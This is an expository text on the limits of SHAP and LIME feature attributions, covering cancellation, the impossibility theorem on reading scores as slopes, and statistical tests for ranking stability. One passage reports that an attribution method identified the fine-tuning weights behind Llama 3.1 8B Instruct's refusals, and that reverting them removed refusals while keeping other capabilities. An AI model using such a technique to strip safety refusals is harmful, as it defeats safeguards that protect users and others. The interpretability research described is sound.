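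A milder replacement uses the share of inputs with a similar output instead of the all-or-nothing test. On the tree, with a tolerance of zero, it gives ½ and 0. Létoffé and colleagues ran the ordinary SHAP software with this change on six decision trees. Over 112 inputs, the unmodified software scored some irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. Because they had already used these trees to illustrate SHAP's failures, the 43 cases are weak evidence of how often failures occur in ordinary models. The milder version also comes with no guarantee, because its contributions can still be negative.

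For larger models, the 2026 overview reports results from nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores from a sample of inputs. In nuSHAP, a set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled input with the same values for those features has a similar output. This test works for yes/no features but can fail for continuous ones. If no other record in the sample has the applicant's exact income, income automatically counts as sufficient. If the applicant's value is unique for every feature, each feature is sufficient alone and all of them get the same score, regardless of how the model uses them.

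The overview compares the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, measuring overlap near the top of the rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on the iris flower data, 0.37 on the income data called "adult" and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues describe these results as showing essentially no correlation, which fits the digits but hardly fits the flowers. Low overlap shows only that the two programs rank features differently. It counts against SHAP only if one already accepts logical relevance as the right standard.

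### The defence from success

Létoffé and colleagues quote a 2025 defence of SHAP by He and Shaposhnik, who wrote that it had proved effective in practice and had contributed to discoveries published in leading journals. He and Shaposhnik also noted that Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP.

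The critics are right that no one can learn what a zero means from citations. Their call for reassessment is harder to judge, because their examples prove that cancellation can happen but don't show that it affected those studies. Raskutti and colleagues, writing about causal Shapley values, know of no evidence that cancellation is common in applications and of no general condition that rules it out. They also suggest that two methods may disagree because they answer different questions. That is consistent with the tree example, where both calculations are correct.

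A researcher can check for cancellation in a particular case. Software that estimates Shapley values by sampling orders of arrival already computes each feature's contributions before averaging them, so it could report the largest positive and negative ones beside the score. For the tree, it would report +0.25 and −0.25 for $x_1$, whereas a feature that the model ignores would get two zeros under the interventional version.

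## Whether a score predicts the effect of changing a feature

People often want to act on an attribution. An applicant who sees a positive score beside savings may take it as advice to save more, and researchers sometimes describe scores in similar terms. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* explains predicted risks with interventional Shapley values and says a positive attribution means that the feature generally increases the model's output.

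A feature's score does not predict the effect of changing that feature, even in a linear model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) restates that the interventional score in a linear model is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its average. If income has a positive coefficient, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score for it, even though raising that income would raise the prediction. A reader can work out the coefficient's sign by checking whether the applicant's value is above or below average. For example, if the value is above average and the score is negative, the coefficient must be negative.

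The correction can fail when the model is curved. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x^2 - x$, with one input, and the background data have mean 0 and mean square 0.75. The average output is then 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. At $x = 1$ the prediction is 0, so the SHAP score is −0.75. The value is above average and the score is negative, but the slope at $x = 1$ is $2x - 1 = +1$, so raising $x$ raises the output.

The curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point at ½. A health model might relate risk to body weight this way. Someone slightly above the healthiest weight still has a lower risk than the average person, so weight gets a negative score, even though gaining weight would increase their risk.

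Changing the background can also reverse the sign of a feature's score, even if the model and the person stay the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the model $x_1 - x_2^2$ for a person with $x_2 = 4$. The slope in $x_2$ at that point is −8, whatever the background. If the background values of $x_2$ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, their mean square is 13 and the score of $x_2$ is −16 + 13 = −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, their mean square is 28 and the score is −16 + 28 = +12.

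### The theorem

Kumar and colleagues had already given a one-feature example in which a positive score would wrongly lead a reader to raise the feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked more generally, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, whether any way of reading the scores could avoid such mistakes.

They treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about how the model behaves near $x$, for instance that raising a feature slightly lowers the output ($H_0$) or raises it ($H_1$). Let $F_0$ and $F_1$ be the sets of models for which each is true. A test $h$ takes the list of scores $\phi(f,x)$ and returns the probability with which the user chooses $H_1$. Its *specificity* is the probability of correctly choosing $H_0$, and its *sensitivity* the probability of correctly choosing $H_1$, each for the least favourable model:

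$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in F_0} \bigl[1 - h(\phi(f,x))\bigr], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\phi(f,x))$$

A user who ignores the scores and guesses $H_1$ with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, which always add up to 1.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is efficiency, with the average output over the background as the reference. Linearity has a special sense here. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$, then feature $j$ must get the score that $g_j$ would get by itself. Interventional SHAP meets this condition because it is additive and gives unused features zero. Conditional SHAP may not, since a correlated feature can take some of the credit. Together, completeness and linearity fix the scores of every such model:

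$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[g_j(X_j)\bigr]$$

The first assumption about the setting is that the question is local, meaning it concerns the model's outputs in some region around $x$, and that the background puts some weight outside that region. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any relevant behaviour inside the region with very different outputs outside it. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet this second requirement, and neural networks meet it easily.

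Under these assumptions, every test based on the scores satisfies

$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1$$

No reading of the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

To see why, suppose we take one additive model from $F_0$ and one from $F_1$, and raise or lower each model's outputs away from $x$ while leaving them unchanged near $x$. This changes the average $\mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)]$, and therefore the score, but not which hypothesis is true. We can therefore adjust both models until they have the same list of scores, $c$. The test then returns $H_1$ with the same probability, $h(c)$, for both. Its specificity is at most $1 - h(c)$ and its sensitivity is at most $h(c)$, so their sum is at most 1.

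The quadratic shows how simple the adjustment can be. If the background is spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, its mean is 0 and its mean square is 0.75, as above. Lowering the model's output by 3 for every $x$ below 0 reduces the average output from 0.75 to −0.75. The score at $x = 1$ therefore rises from −0.75 to +0.75, while the slope there is still +1. (A steep ramp in place of the jump at 0 would keep the model continuous.) Shifting the same outputs by a different amount could produce any other score.

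The straight line $0.75 - 0.75x$ also has the same prediction at $x = 1$, the same average output and the same score of −0.75 as the original quadratic. A reader can't tell the two models apart from these values, but the line's output falls as $x$ rises.

### A common misreading

The theorem concerns what a user can infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata, so that methods are bound to disagree. But interventional SHAP satisfies both conditions. The theorem also doesn't explain why methods disagree, because its proof relies on the fact that all methods that satisfy both conditions with the same background give identical scores on additive models.

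Other theorems do have the form that Sarpong and Commey describe. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no single attribution method can always point to a change that would help the user and also vary smoothly with the input. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a value of at least 1 or at most −1, and applicants can change their value by at most 1. Someone at 0.5 has to go up, so a helpful score there is positive, and someone at −0.5 has to go down, so a helpful score there is negative. A score that varies smoothly between them must pass through zero, where it points to no change even though at least one would work. Fokkema and colleagues suggest allowing several attributions in one explanation, which could then show an applicant at 0 both routes to approval.

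*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another such result, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. Completeness here describes the ranking, not whether the scores add up.

### Trained networks and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks, ten for each dataset, on two tasks. One was *recourse*, which means finding which way to move a feature to get a better output. The other was detecting a *spurious feature*, one the model should not use, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray. The theorem applies to both tasks because they depend on how the output responds when a feature changes near $x$. The researchers compared SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and LIME with the much simpler procedure of changing the feature, running the model again and looking at the output. They concluded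 that repeated queries of this kind can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

The comparison favours direct queries because it defines the correct answer by what the model does on altered inputs. This supports the paper's advice to state the question precisely before choosing a method. However, the paper's recourse test is harsher on SHAP than necessary. It reads the raw sign of a score as the direction in which to change the feature, and SHAP can fail that test on a linear model for any applicant whose value for the feature is below average. The theorem doesn't have this weakness because it covers every possible test, including one that accounts for the applicant's position relative to the average.

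The quadratic shows how the methods differ. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from a reference input to $x$, then multiplies by the distance. Using the evenly spread background for SHAP and LIME, the results at $x = 1$ are:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference 0 | 0 |
| Tabular LIME, four bins | −0.75 |
| Gradient | +1 |
| Direct query, raising $x$ to 1.1 | output rises by 0.11 |

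A method can give the wrong answer even when the theorem doesn't cover it. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it still fails here because its bins hide the slope within the applicant's quarter of the population. A version of LIME that made small continuous changes around $x$ would find the output rising.

The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a very small change, but people usually make larger ones. If the lender approves outputs of at least 0.5, the applicant at $x = 1$ can get approved by raising $x$ to about 1.37 or lowering it to about −0.37. The gradient points only toward the increase and doesn't show how large it must be. Querying the model directly can find both values of $x$.

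Such queries also take little computation when only one feature is in question. If 5% of the values within an applicant's reach would change the decision, 60 values drawn at random from that range have about a 95% chance of including at least one such value. Searching over several features is harder because the number of combinations grows quickly. The lender would have to run the queries, and they would still only show the effect of changing entries on the form, which may differ from the effect of changing the applicant's actual circumstances.

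### Is a worst case fair to trained models?

The proof lowers a model's outputs wherever the argument requires. But if the background consists of real people, a model altered for half of them would predict badly for that half, and training would normally remove the alteration. For someone at $x = 0$, the quadratic outputs 0 and the straight line outputs 0.75, so data on such people would show which model was wrong.

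This defence is limited because it relies on data about other people, while the user in the theorem has only the scores. Anyone with those data could also examine how the output changes with $x$. The problem also remains after accurate training if the true relationship is curved. A model that has correctly learned a U-shaped risk will give a person just above the healthiest weight a negative score, even though gaining weight would raise their predicted risk. Interventional SHAP also uses impossible combinations of inputs, where training does little to constrain the outputs.

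A better objection is that users may not need a guarantee and might accept a reading that is right for most models. Suppose the model is $ax^2 + bx$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. At $x = 1$, with the background used above, the score is $0.25a + b$ and the slope is $2a + b$. Their correlation is 0.65, and their signs agree for about 73% of the models, compared with 50% for guessing.

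The advantage nearly disappears if the models can change direction quickly. If a wave, $a\sin 10x + c\cos 10x$, replaces $ax^2$, with $c$ drawn in the same way, the signs agree for only about 52% of the models, because the wave has a large effect on the slope and a much smaller one on the score. So the average result depends on which models are likely, and no single success rate can apply to SHAP in general. A lender could estimate the rate for its own model by comparing scores with direct queries for a sample of applicants, though the queries alone would give the effect of changing the feature for those applicants.

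Günther and colleagues extend the negative result from questions about the neighbourhood of $x$ to predictions anywhere. They call an explanation *informative* if, for some large enough random sample of inputs, it can rule out a pattern of predictions that the prediction at $x$ alone did not. Interventional SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Its scores at $x$ depend only on the average output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x$. A deep enough tree can reproduce any finite set of predictions in tiny leaves that avoid those inputs, and still have the required scores.

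The result holds even if the model is a sum of one-feature trees, with no interactions. It also holds for any finite number of explanations, so collecting SHAP scores for a thousand applicants doesn't solve the problem. Gradients also fail if the slope can change arbitrarily fast, because the model can have the reported slope at $x$ and behave in any way a short distance away.

These results, too, concern what a user can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave for future work the case of a user who rules out models as improbable after many explanations. They also say that their results don't make local explanations useless, since a rough guide can be enough for exploring data or debugging code. A rough guide is not enough for a doctor who uses SHAP scores to predict what would happen if a patient's condition changed.

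### Knowledge that restores the inference

A limit on curvature can make the scores informative about slopes. Take one component $g$ of an additive model, and suppose its second derivative is never larger than $M$ in size. If $\mu$ is the mean of the background, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\bigl|\phi - g'(x)(x - \mu)\bigr| \le \tfrac12 M\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x - X)^2\bigr]$$

For the quadratic, $M = 2$ and $\mathbb{E}[(x - X)^2] = 1.75$, so the error can be as large as 1.75. From a score of −0.75, the user can then conclude only that the slope lies between −2.5 and +1. If the user knew that $M$ was at most 0.8, the error could be no larger than 0.7, and the user could conclude from the same score that the slope was negative.

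Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a more general version that allows interactions between features. They assume efficiency with a fixed reference input, zero scores for unused features, and linearity (the scores of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the models' scores). For each feature, any such method returns the slope times the distance from the reference, plus a remainder. If the scores also change only moderately when the model's outputs change, the remainder is at most a constant times the number of features times the model's largest curvature. The scores therefore indicate the slopes when the model is nearly linear. With many features, the bound may be too loose to be useful, and it doesn't apply directly to a random forest, whose output changes in jumps.

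Limiting the depth of a tree also makes SHAP informative in Günther and colleagues' sense. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ different outputs, so it can't match a large set of predictions and still produce arbitrary SHAP scores. But this only lets the user rule out some patterns of predictions, and doesn't guarantee that the sign of a score shows which way to move a feature.

Monotonicity is more useful for this purpose. Suppose the user knows that increasing a feature always moves the output in the same direction, whatever the other features are, but doesn't know which direction. With a single reference input, every marginal contribution of that feature compares the same two values, so all of them have the same sign or are zero. A positive score then means that the output rises with the feature if the applicant's value is above the reference, and falls with it if the value is below.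 Averaging over many references can mix the two cases, which is another reason to look at the single-reference scores. Lenders often want more income to count in an applicant's favour, and if they build that into the model, the direction is known without computing a score.

*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) proposes a local background, with the reference people drawn from the immediate neighbourhood of $x$. This removes one of the theorem's assumptions but doesn't automatically recover the slope. If the references for the quadratic are 0.9 and 1.1, their average output is 0.01 and the score at $x = 1$ is −0.01, because the differences on the two sides almost cancel. A single reference at 0.9 gives a score of 0.09, and dividing by the distance of 0.1 gives 0.9, close to the true slope of 1. A reader therefore needs to know which side of $x$ the reference is on, as well as that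 it is nearby.

### The objection to efficiency

For a model with one feature, efficiency alone determines the score, which must be $f(x)$ minus the reference output, so a method can't report the slope instead. Returning +1 for the quadratic at $x = 1$ would violate efficiency, even though +1 correctly describes the effect of a small increase. With several features, the scores must still add up to the whole gap between the prediction and the reference, including the effects of outputs far from the applicant. Efficiency can therefore make the scores less useful to someone who wants advice on what to change.

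Taimeskhanov and Garreau call the combination of completeness and zero scores for unused features too restrictive, and keep only linearity. They start with models that are constant inside a box and zero outside it, choose how to score those, and add up the scores to explain more complex models. One choice scores each feature by the model's average output when that feature is fixed and the others vary uniformly over their ranges. These scores give up completeness but still don't measure slopes. If the quadratic model had a second, unused feature, $x$ would score $f(x)$, which is 0 at $x = 1$ and doesn't indicate what the output would be at $x = 1.1$.

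A defender of SHAP can answer that it was never meant to measure slopes. It divides up the difference between a prediction and a reference, and it does so correctly for the quadratic, where a person at $x = 1$ has an output 0.75 below the average. Even critics such as Kumar and colleagues agree that Shapley-based methods do not explicitly try to tell users how to change. This seems enough to defend the mathematics, but not a chart that shows an applicant the scores without naming the reference. The applicant could easily confuse "lower than average" with "would fall if you increased it", when an output below the average can in fact rise as the feature increases.

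Some researchers have modified SHAP to address the effect of changing a feature. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) uses inputs that receive a different decision as the background, and adds an arrow to each score to show whether those inputs have higher or lower values of the feature. In the quadratic example with approval at 0.5, an approved reference at 1.4 has an output of 0.56. The applicant's score is −0.56, and the arrow points up. The score shows how much the applicant loses compared with the reference, and the arrow shows the direction of the change. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) lists efficiency among the differences between SHAP and counterfactual explanations, which show what to change to get another decision. It modifies SHAP on those points, making it equivalent to counting how often each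 feature appears in such changes.

*Prospector Heads* (2024) describes a method for finding the relevant parts of large inputs. The method avoids the theorem's conditions because its scores need not add up to the prediction, and the paper cites the theorem as one of the main motivations for the design.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) follows Bilodeau and colleagues' advice more directly. Its method scores the internal parts of a language model instead of its input features. It learns an order in which to keep parts so that the model does as well as possible on a task the user chooses, while the parts not kept take their values from a different input. Arora, Acharya and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply. The first is that the method produces an ordering, which stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. This reason is weak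 by itself, because the theorem covers any conclusion drawn from complete and linear scores, including a ranking. The second, better reason is that the scores come from optimising the task, not from a fixed set of criteria.

The method scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues also used it to rank the weight changes that fine-tuning had made to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by their effect on the model's refusals to answer. When they restored the top 1% of the weights to their earlier values, the model stopped refusing but kept its other capabilities.

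## Whether a ranking repeats when the explanation is run again

Running KernelSHAP or LIME twice on the same prediction can produce two different feature rankings. KernelSHAP uses a random sample of feature coalitions, and LIME uses a random set of altered copies of the input, so the top features depend partly on which samples are drawn.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest of 500 trees on breast cancer data with 30 features, then ran LIME 100 times on one case. Each run used 1,000 altered copies of the case and returned five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, report that SHAP explanations can also differ substantially between runs on the same model and input, and they advise treating a single run as one draw from a distribution. TreeSHAP is an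 exception because it doesn't sample coalitions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) ran it ten times on the same input and got the same scores each time.

### Errors in scores and errors in order

Suppose an applicant's exact scores are 0.30 for income, 0.10 for savings and 0.08 for existing debts, and the program estimates each with a standard error of 0.02. Some places in the ranking are more stable than others, even though the standard errors are equal. Income is far enough ahead that it will almost never lose first place, but savings and debts will come out in the wrong order in about 24% of runs. Halving the standard errors takes four times as many samples and still leaves an 8% chance of a swap. If the exact scores for savings and debts were equal, either order would be equally likely at any sample size.

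Zhou and colleagues found the same thing in a simple setting. They fitted a Lasso to a linear function of three independent features with coefficients of 1, 0.75 and 0.7, using 1,000 samples and no noise in the output. In about 20% of runs, the second and third features entered the model in the wrong order.

What matters for the order of features $i$ and $j$ is the error in the difference between their scores. If $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of their sampled contributions, the variance of the difference is

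$$\sigma_{ij}^2 = \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}_{ij}$$

where $\text{Cov}_{ij}$ is the covariance of the two contributions. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, use the last term to save computation. Their method draws one coalition and measures how the output changes when each feature joins or leaves it. Because every feature faces the same coalitions, an unusual draw tends to push their estimates in the same direction, and part of the error cancels when we compare them. In their experiments, the estimators that were best at getting all the scores right were not always the best at finding the top features.

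### Is the winner really first?

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a way to check how much of a ranking to trust. They treat each estimated score as the exact score plus a normally distributed (bell-shaped) error. This is reasonable when the program samples orders of arrival, since each score is then an average of many marginal contributions. If a feature's contributions have standard deviation $s$ and the program samples $n$ of them, the standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$. For KernelSHAP, whose estimates are also approximately normal, Goldwasser and Hooker get the standard errors by refitting the regression to 250 resampled versions of the data.

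There are two problems with the obvious check, an ordinary one-sided test of the feature with the highest estimate against the feature with the second highest.

The first problem is that we choose the winner after seeing the data. If two features have equal exact scores, one will still have the higher estimate, and a test at the 5% level will wrongly confirm that ranking 10% of the time, because either feature could be the one with the higher estimate. Testing at the 2.5% level fixes this by raising the required gap from 1.645 to 1.96 standard errors.

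The second problem is that some scores are noisier than others, so the rival hardest to distinguish from the winner may be in third place or lower. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) gives an example with five variables in which testing the winner against only the runner-up, at a nominal 5% level, confirms the wrong winner at least 34.4% of the time. The paper's test, which Goldwasser and Hooker apply to feature scores, compares the winner with every rival. Let the winner's estimate be $x_1$ with standard error $\sigma_1$, and a rival's $x_j$ with standard error $\sigma_j$.

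1. Suppose the two exact scores are equal. The best guess at their common value is an average that gives more weight to the more precise estimate:
$$\bar\mu_{1j} = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_j, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2}$$
2. Under that supposition, calculate the probability that the winner's estimate would be as high as $x_1$, counting only the cases in which it beats all the other features:
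$$p_{1j} = \frac{1 - \Phi\bigl((x_1 - \bar\mu_{1j})/\bar\sigma_{1j}\bigr)}{1 - \Phi\bigl((\bar\eta_{1j} - \bar\mu_{1j})/\bar\sigma_{1j}\bigr)}, \qquad \bar\sigma_{1j} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2}}$$
Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\bar\eta_{1j}$ is either $\bar\mu_{1j}$ or the highest estimate among the remaining features, whichever is larger.
3. Repeat this for every rival and keep the largest $p_{1j}$. If it is no more than the chosen error rate $\alpha$, the winner is verified.

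Suppose three features have estimates of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, with standard errors of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.10. Comparing the first feature with the second gives a $p$-value of 0.0004, but comparing it with the third gives 0.32, because the third score is so uncertain that its exact value could easily be above 0.30. The test therefore does not verify that the first feature ranks highest, despite the strong evidence that it outranks the second.

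The threshold doesn't need to be stricter to account for the number of tests, because the winner has to pass all of them. If any rival has an equal or higher exact score, the winner passes the test against that rival with probability at most $\alpha$, so the probability that it passes every test is also at most $\alpha$.

### Further down the ranking

To check more places, we test the second feature against everything below it, then the third, and stop at the first failure. If this verifies $K$ places, the chance that any of them is out of order is at most $\alpha$. Again, we don't need to correct for the number of tests, because an error can occur only if the first place where the order is wrong passes its test, and the chance of that is at most $\alpha$.

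Sometimes a reader only needs to know which features belong in the top $K$, in any order. Goldwasser and colleagues' procedure fixes $K$ in advance and tests each of the top $K$ features against each feature outside the set. With estimates of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10 and standard errors of 0.02, it verifies the top two as a set, although the first two estimates are too close to tell which feature ranks first. This is enough for a lender who may list two main reasons for a decision, but not for one who must name a single reason.

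The guarantee applies to one explanation at a time, so a lender who verifies the top feature for 1,000 applicants at the 5% level could have the wrong top feature for up to 50 of them on average.

### Sampling until the order is clear

Drawing more samples and repeating the same test whenever it fails inflates the error rate, because each new look at the data is another chance for a gap to appear by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms to deal with this.

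SPRT-SHAP uses KernelSHAP and keeps all its samples. It replaces the $p$-value with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the data fit the observed gap than no gap at all. This follows Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test, designed for data that keep arriving. Sampling stops when the ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, where $\beta$ is a second error rate that Goldwasser and Hooker set at 0.2. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the ratio has to reach 8. Against the runner-up, the test needs a gap of about 2.35 standard errors instead of 1.645, and therefore about twice as many samples.

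StableSHAP samples orders of arrival separately for each feature, starting with 100 contributions per feature. When it can't separate two features, it discards the samples for those two and draws new ones. If both features get the same number, the formula is

$$n' = \left(\frac{Z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2 (s_i^2 + s_j^2)$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ and $\hat\phi_j$ are the estimated scores, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the standard deviations of their sampled contributions, and $Z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.645 for an error rate of 10%. If the gap is 0.02 and both standard deviations are 0.2, then

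$$n' = \left(\frac{1.645}{0.02}\right)^2 (0.04 + 0.04) \approx 540$$

samples per feature. Half the gap needs four times as many, about 2,160. Goldwasser and Hooker capped the number at 10,000 per feature, which at this noise level is enough for gaps down to about 0.005. If the two features shared their coalitions and their contributions had a correlation of 0.5, 270 samples would do the work of 540. StableSHAP can't take advantage of this because its test assumes independent errors.

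The formula underestimates the sample size needed to pass reliably. It gives the size at which a gap of 0.02 would, on average, fall exactly on the threshold, so a fresh sample of 540 passes only about half the time. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a small buffer, such as 10%, but that barely raises the chance of passing. A 90% chance requires about 1,700 samples per feature.

Discarding old samples also doesn't fully solve the problem of repeated testing. It makes each new test independent of the last, but every extra test adds another chance of error. If two features have equal scores, each test at the 10% level has a 10% chance of verifying an order that doesn't exist, and three tests have a 27% chance of doing so at least once. The cap on samples limits the number of tests, but the error rate can still exceed the stated one when features are nearly tied.

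### How much of a ranking holds up

Goldwasser and Hooker tested their methods on small neural networks trained on five public datasets. The datasets had 12 to 30 features and covered incomes, bank customers, credit and breast cancer. They took 30 inputs from each dataset, explained each input 50 times, and treated the most common ranking among the 50 runs as the correct one.

When the method was used to check finished explanations, its error rate stayed within the limit on every input. The highest error rates were 4%, 8% and 12%, for limits of 5%, 10% and 20% respectively. These rates are less impressive than they look, because a run that verifies nothing counts as correct.

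For more than a quarter of the inputs in German Credit, which has 20 features, the method could not verify even the top feature at the 5% level. The median number of verified places in the ranking rose from one to two as the allowed error rate increased to 20%, and the method never verified more than six. Each explanation used 2,088 samples, the default for KernelSHAP in the shap package, so an ordinary user should expect similar results on similar data. An unverified top feature may still be correct, but the sample can't rule out a rival at the chosen error rate.

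The two sampling algorithms also stayed within the error limits Goldwasser and Hooker had set. StableSHAP's worst error rates were exactly at those limits, 10% and 20%. SPRT-SHAP's error rate never exceeded 8%, but the algorithm could almost never verify the order of the top five features. Goldwasser and Hooker counted only inputs on which an algorithm verified all the places in at least 90% of runs. This excludes most near-ties, where wrong orders are most likely, so the results are good evidence for well-separated features but provide little evidence about near-ties.

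StableSHAP allocates its samples sensibly. For one person in the income data, it took only the initial 100 samples for marital status, which scored far above every other feature, and took more for the features whose ranks were in doubt. When Goldwasser and Hooker divided the same total number of samples equally among features, the rankings had more errors in every setting, often above the limit.

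### LIME and S-LIME

With its Lasso option, LIME picks features one at a time. At each step it adds the feature most correlated with the linear model's remaining error, so an accidental early choice can affect all the later ones.

S-LIME, Zhou and colleagues' modification, adds a test at each step. It compares the two leading candidates and estimates the probability that they would swap if LIME drew new copies. If this probability $p$ is above the limit $\alpha$, S-LIME increases the number of copies from $n$ to

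$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

and starts again, where $Z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. With 1,000 copies, a 20% chance of a swap and a limit of 5%, the next round uses about 3,800. A cap stops the process when two features are too close to separate.

Zhou and colleagues measured stability by dividing the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. In a model predicting sepsis from 600 inputs (25 hospital measurements at 24 time points), the average overlap of the top five was 0.34 for LIME and 0.99 for S-LIME. On the breast cancer data, it was 0.80 for LIME and 0.84 for S-LIME. S-LIME could use up to 100,000 copies for sepsis and 10,000 for breast cancer, while LIME always used 1,000, so much of the improvement may come from sampling more. S-LIME is useful because it determines how much more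 to sample.

S-LIME does not guarantee the whole ranking, because it compares only the top two candidates and doesn't correct for testing at several steps. Goldwasser and Hooker corrected for this by dividing the error rate by twice the number of features in the list, so with five features and a limit of 10%, each test runs at 1%. They still had to assume that the runner-up is always the candidate most likely to overtake the leader. The highest error rate was 8%, with a limit of 20%. The top-five rankings had no errors on the three datasets where the procedure succeeded often enough to measure an error rate. On the other two, it usually couldn't verify all five places.

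Goldwasser and Hooker used a small tolerance setting in the S-LIME software to make it faster, and they acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary. Larger tolerances sometimes made the program report success without controlling the error rate.

The known theoretical bounds are of little use for choosing the number of copies beforehand. In *What does LIME really see in images?*, the number of copies that guarantees coefficients close to their limit grows with the seventh power of the number of image patches. The bound in *GLIME* (2023) contains a factor of $2^{4d}$ for $d$ features, which is about a trillion for ten features. Both bounds give a sufficient number of copies, which can be far more than LIME needs.

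### What the guarantees assume

Goldwasser and Hooker's guarantee assumes that the estimates are normal, unbiased and independent, and that their standard errors are known. KernelSHAP breaks the independence assumption because its scores must add up to a fixed total, so if one is too high, the others together must be too low. With 20 equally noisy features, the average correlation between their errors is about −0.05, and differences between scores are about 3% noisier than the test assumes. That is probably too little to matter, which fits KernelSHAP's low error rates in the experiments. The effect would be much larger with only three or four features, but the exact scores can then be computed from only 8 or 16 coalitions. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (2025) develops tests that allow any pattern of correlation, though they still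 assume normal errors.

One can avoid the normality assumption at a high price. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives a bound that requires only independently sampled orders and contributions of limited size. If no contribution is larger than $B$ in absolute value, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of $d$ estimated scores is within

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d/\delta)}{M}}$$

of its exact value after $M$ orders. To separate two scores that are 0.02 apart, both errors must be below 0.01. For a model that outputs a probability, $B$ is at most 1, and with 20 features and $\delta = 0.1$ the bound calls for about 120,000 orders. The formula based on normal errors gave 540. Most of the difference comes from allowing for the worst possible contributions instead of using the standard deviation of 0.2.

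Another option is to accept a slightly wrong answer. Kolpaczki and colleagues describe SHAP@K, a 2024 method that allows a feature into the top $K$ if its exact score is within a chosen margin of the true cut-off. The method then doesn't have to separate near-ties. This seems right for someone exploring a model, but it would be harder to defend to an applicant whose stated reason for refusal was actually the second most important one.

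Several papers from 2026 offer confidence statements about SHAP that don't cover variation between repeated runs. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for a feature's average absolute or squared score over a population. The scores describe the true relationship between features and outcome, not a particular trained model, so the interval reflects uncertainty from limited data. It doesn't measure whether an individual applicant's ranking would repeat.

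The intervals from Whitehouse and colleagues assume independent records and a bounded outcome. They also assume that the mixed inputs SHAP creates, such as one person's income with another's savings, could really occur, which fails when two features always agree. The error in the estimated scores must more than halve when the number of records grows sixteenfold. The average absolute score, which people usually report, requires a further condition on how individual scores are spread near zero. The usual interval is not justified for a completely irrelevant feature, so Whitehouse and colleagues widen it by setting a minimum for the estimated variance.

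*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) treats the trained model as fixed and tests a feature's overall importance using the scores of people outside the training data. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) addresses the difficulty of testing features that were selected because their Shapley values were high.

Scores from deterministic software can still be uncertain. TreeSHAP can calculate exact scores from a decision tree's leaf values, but those values are uncertain because each is an average over a limited number of training records. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) therefore gives each score a range. It warns against comparing two features' ranges directly, since the extremes may come from different leaf values, and recommends comparing the two scores under the same leaf values each time.

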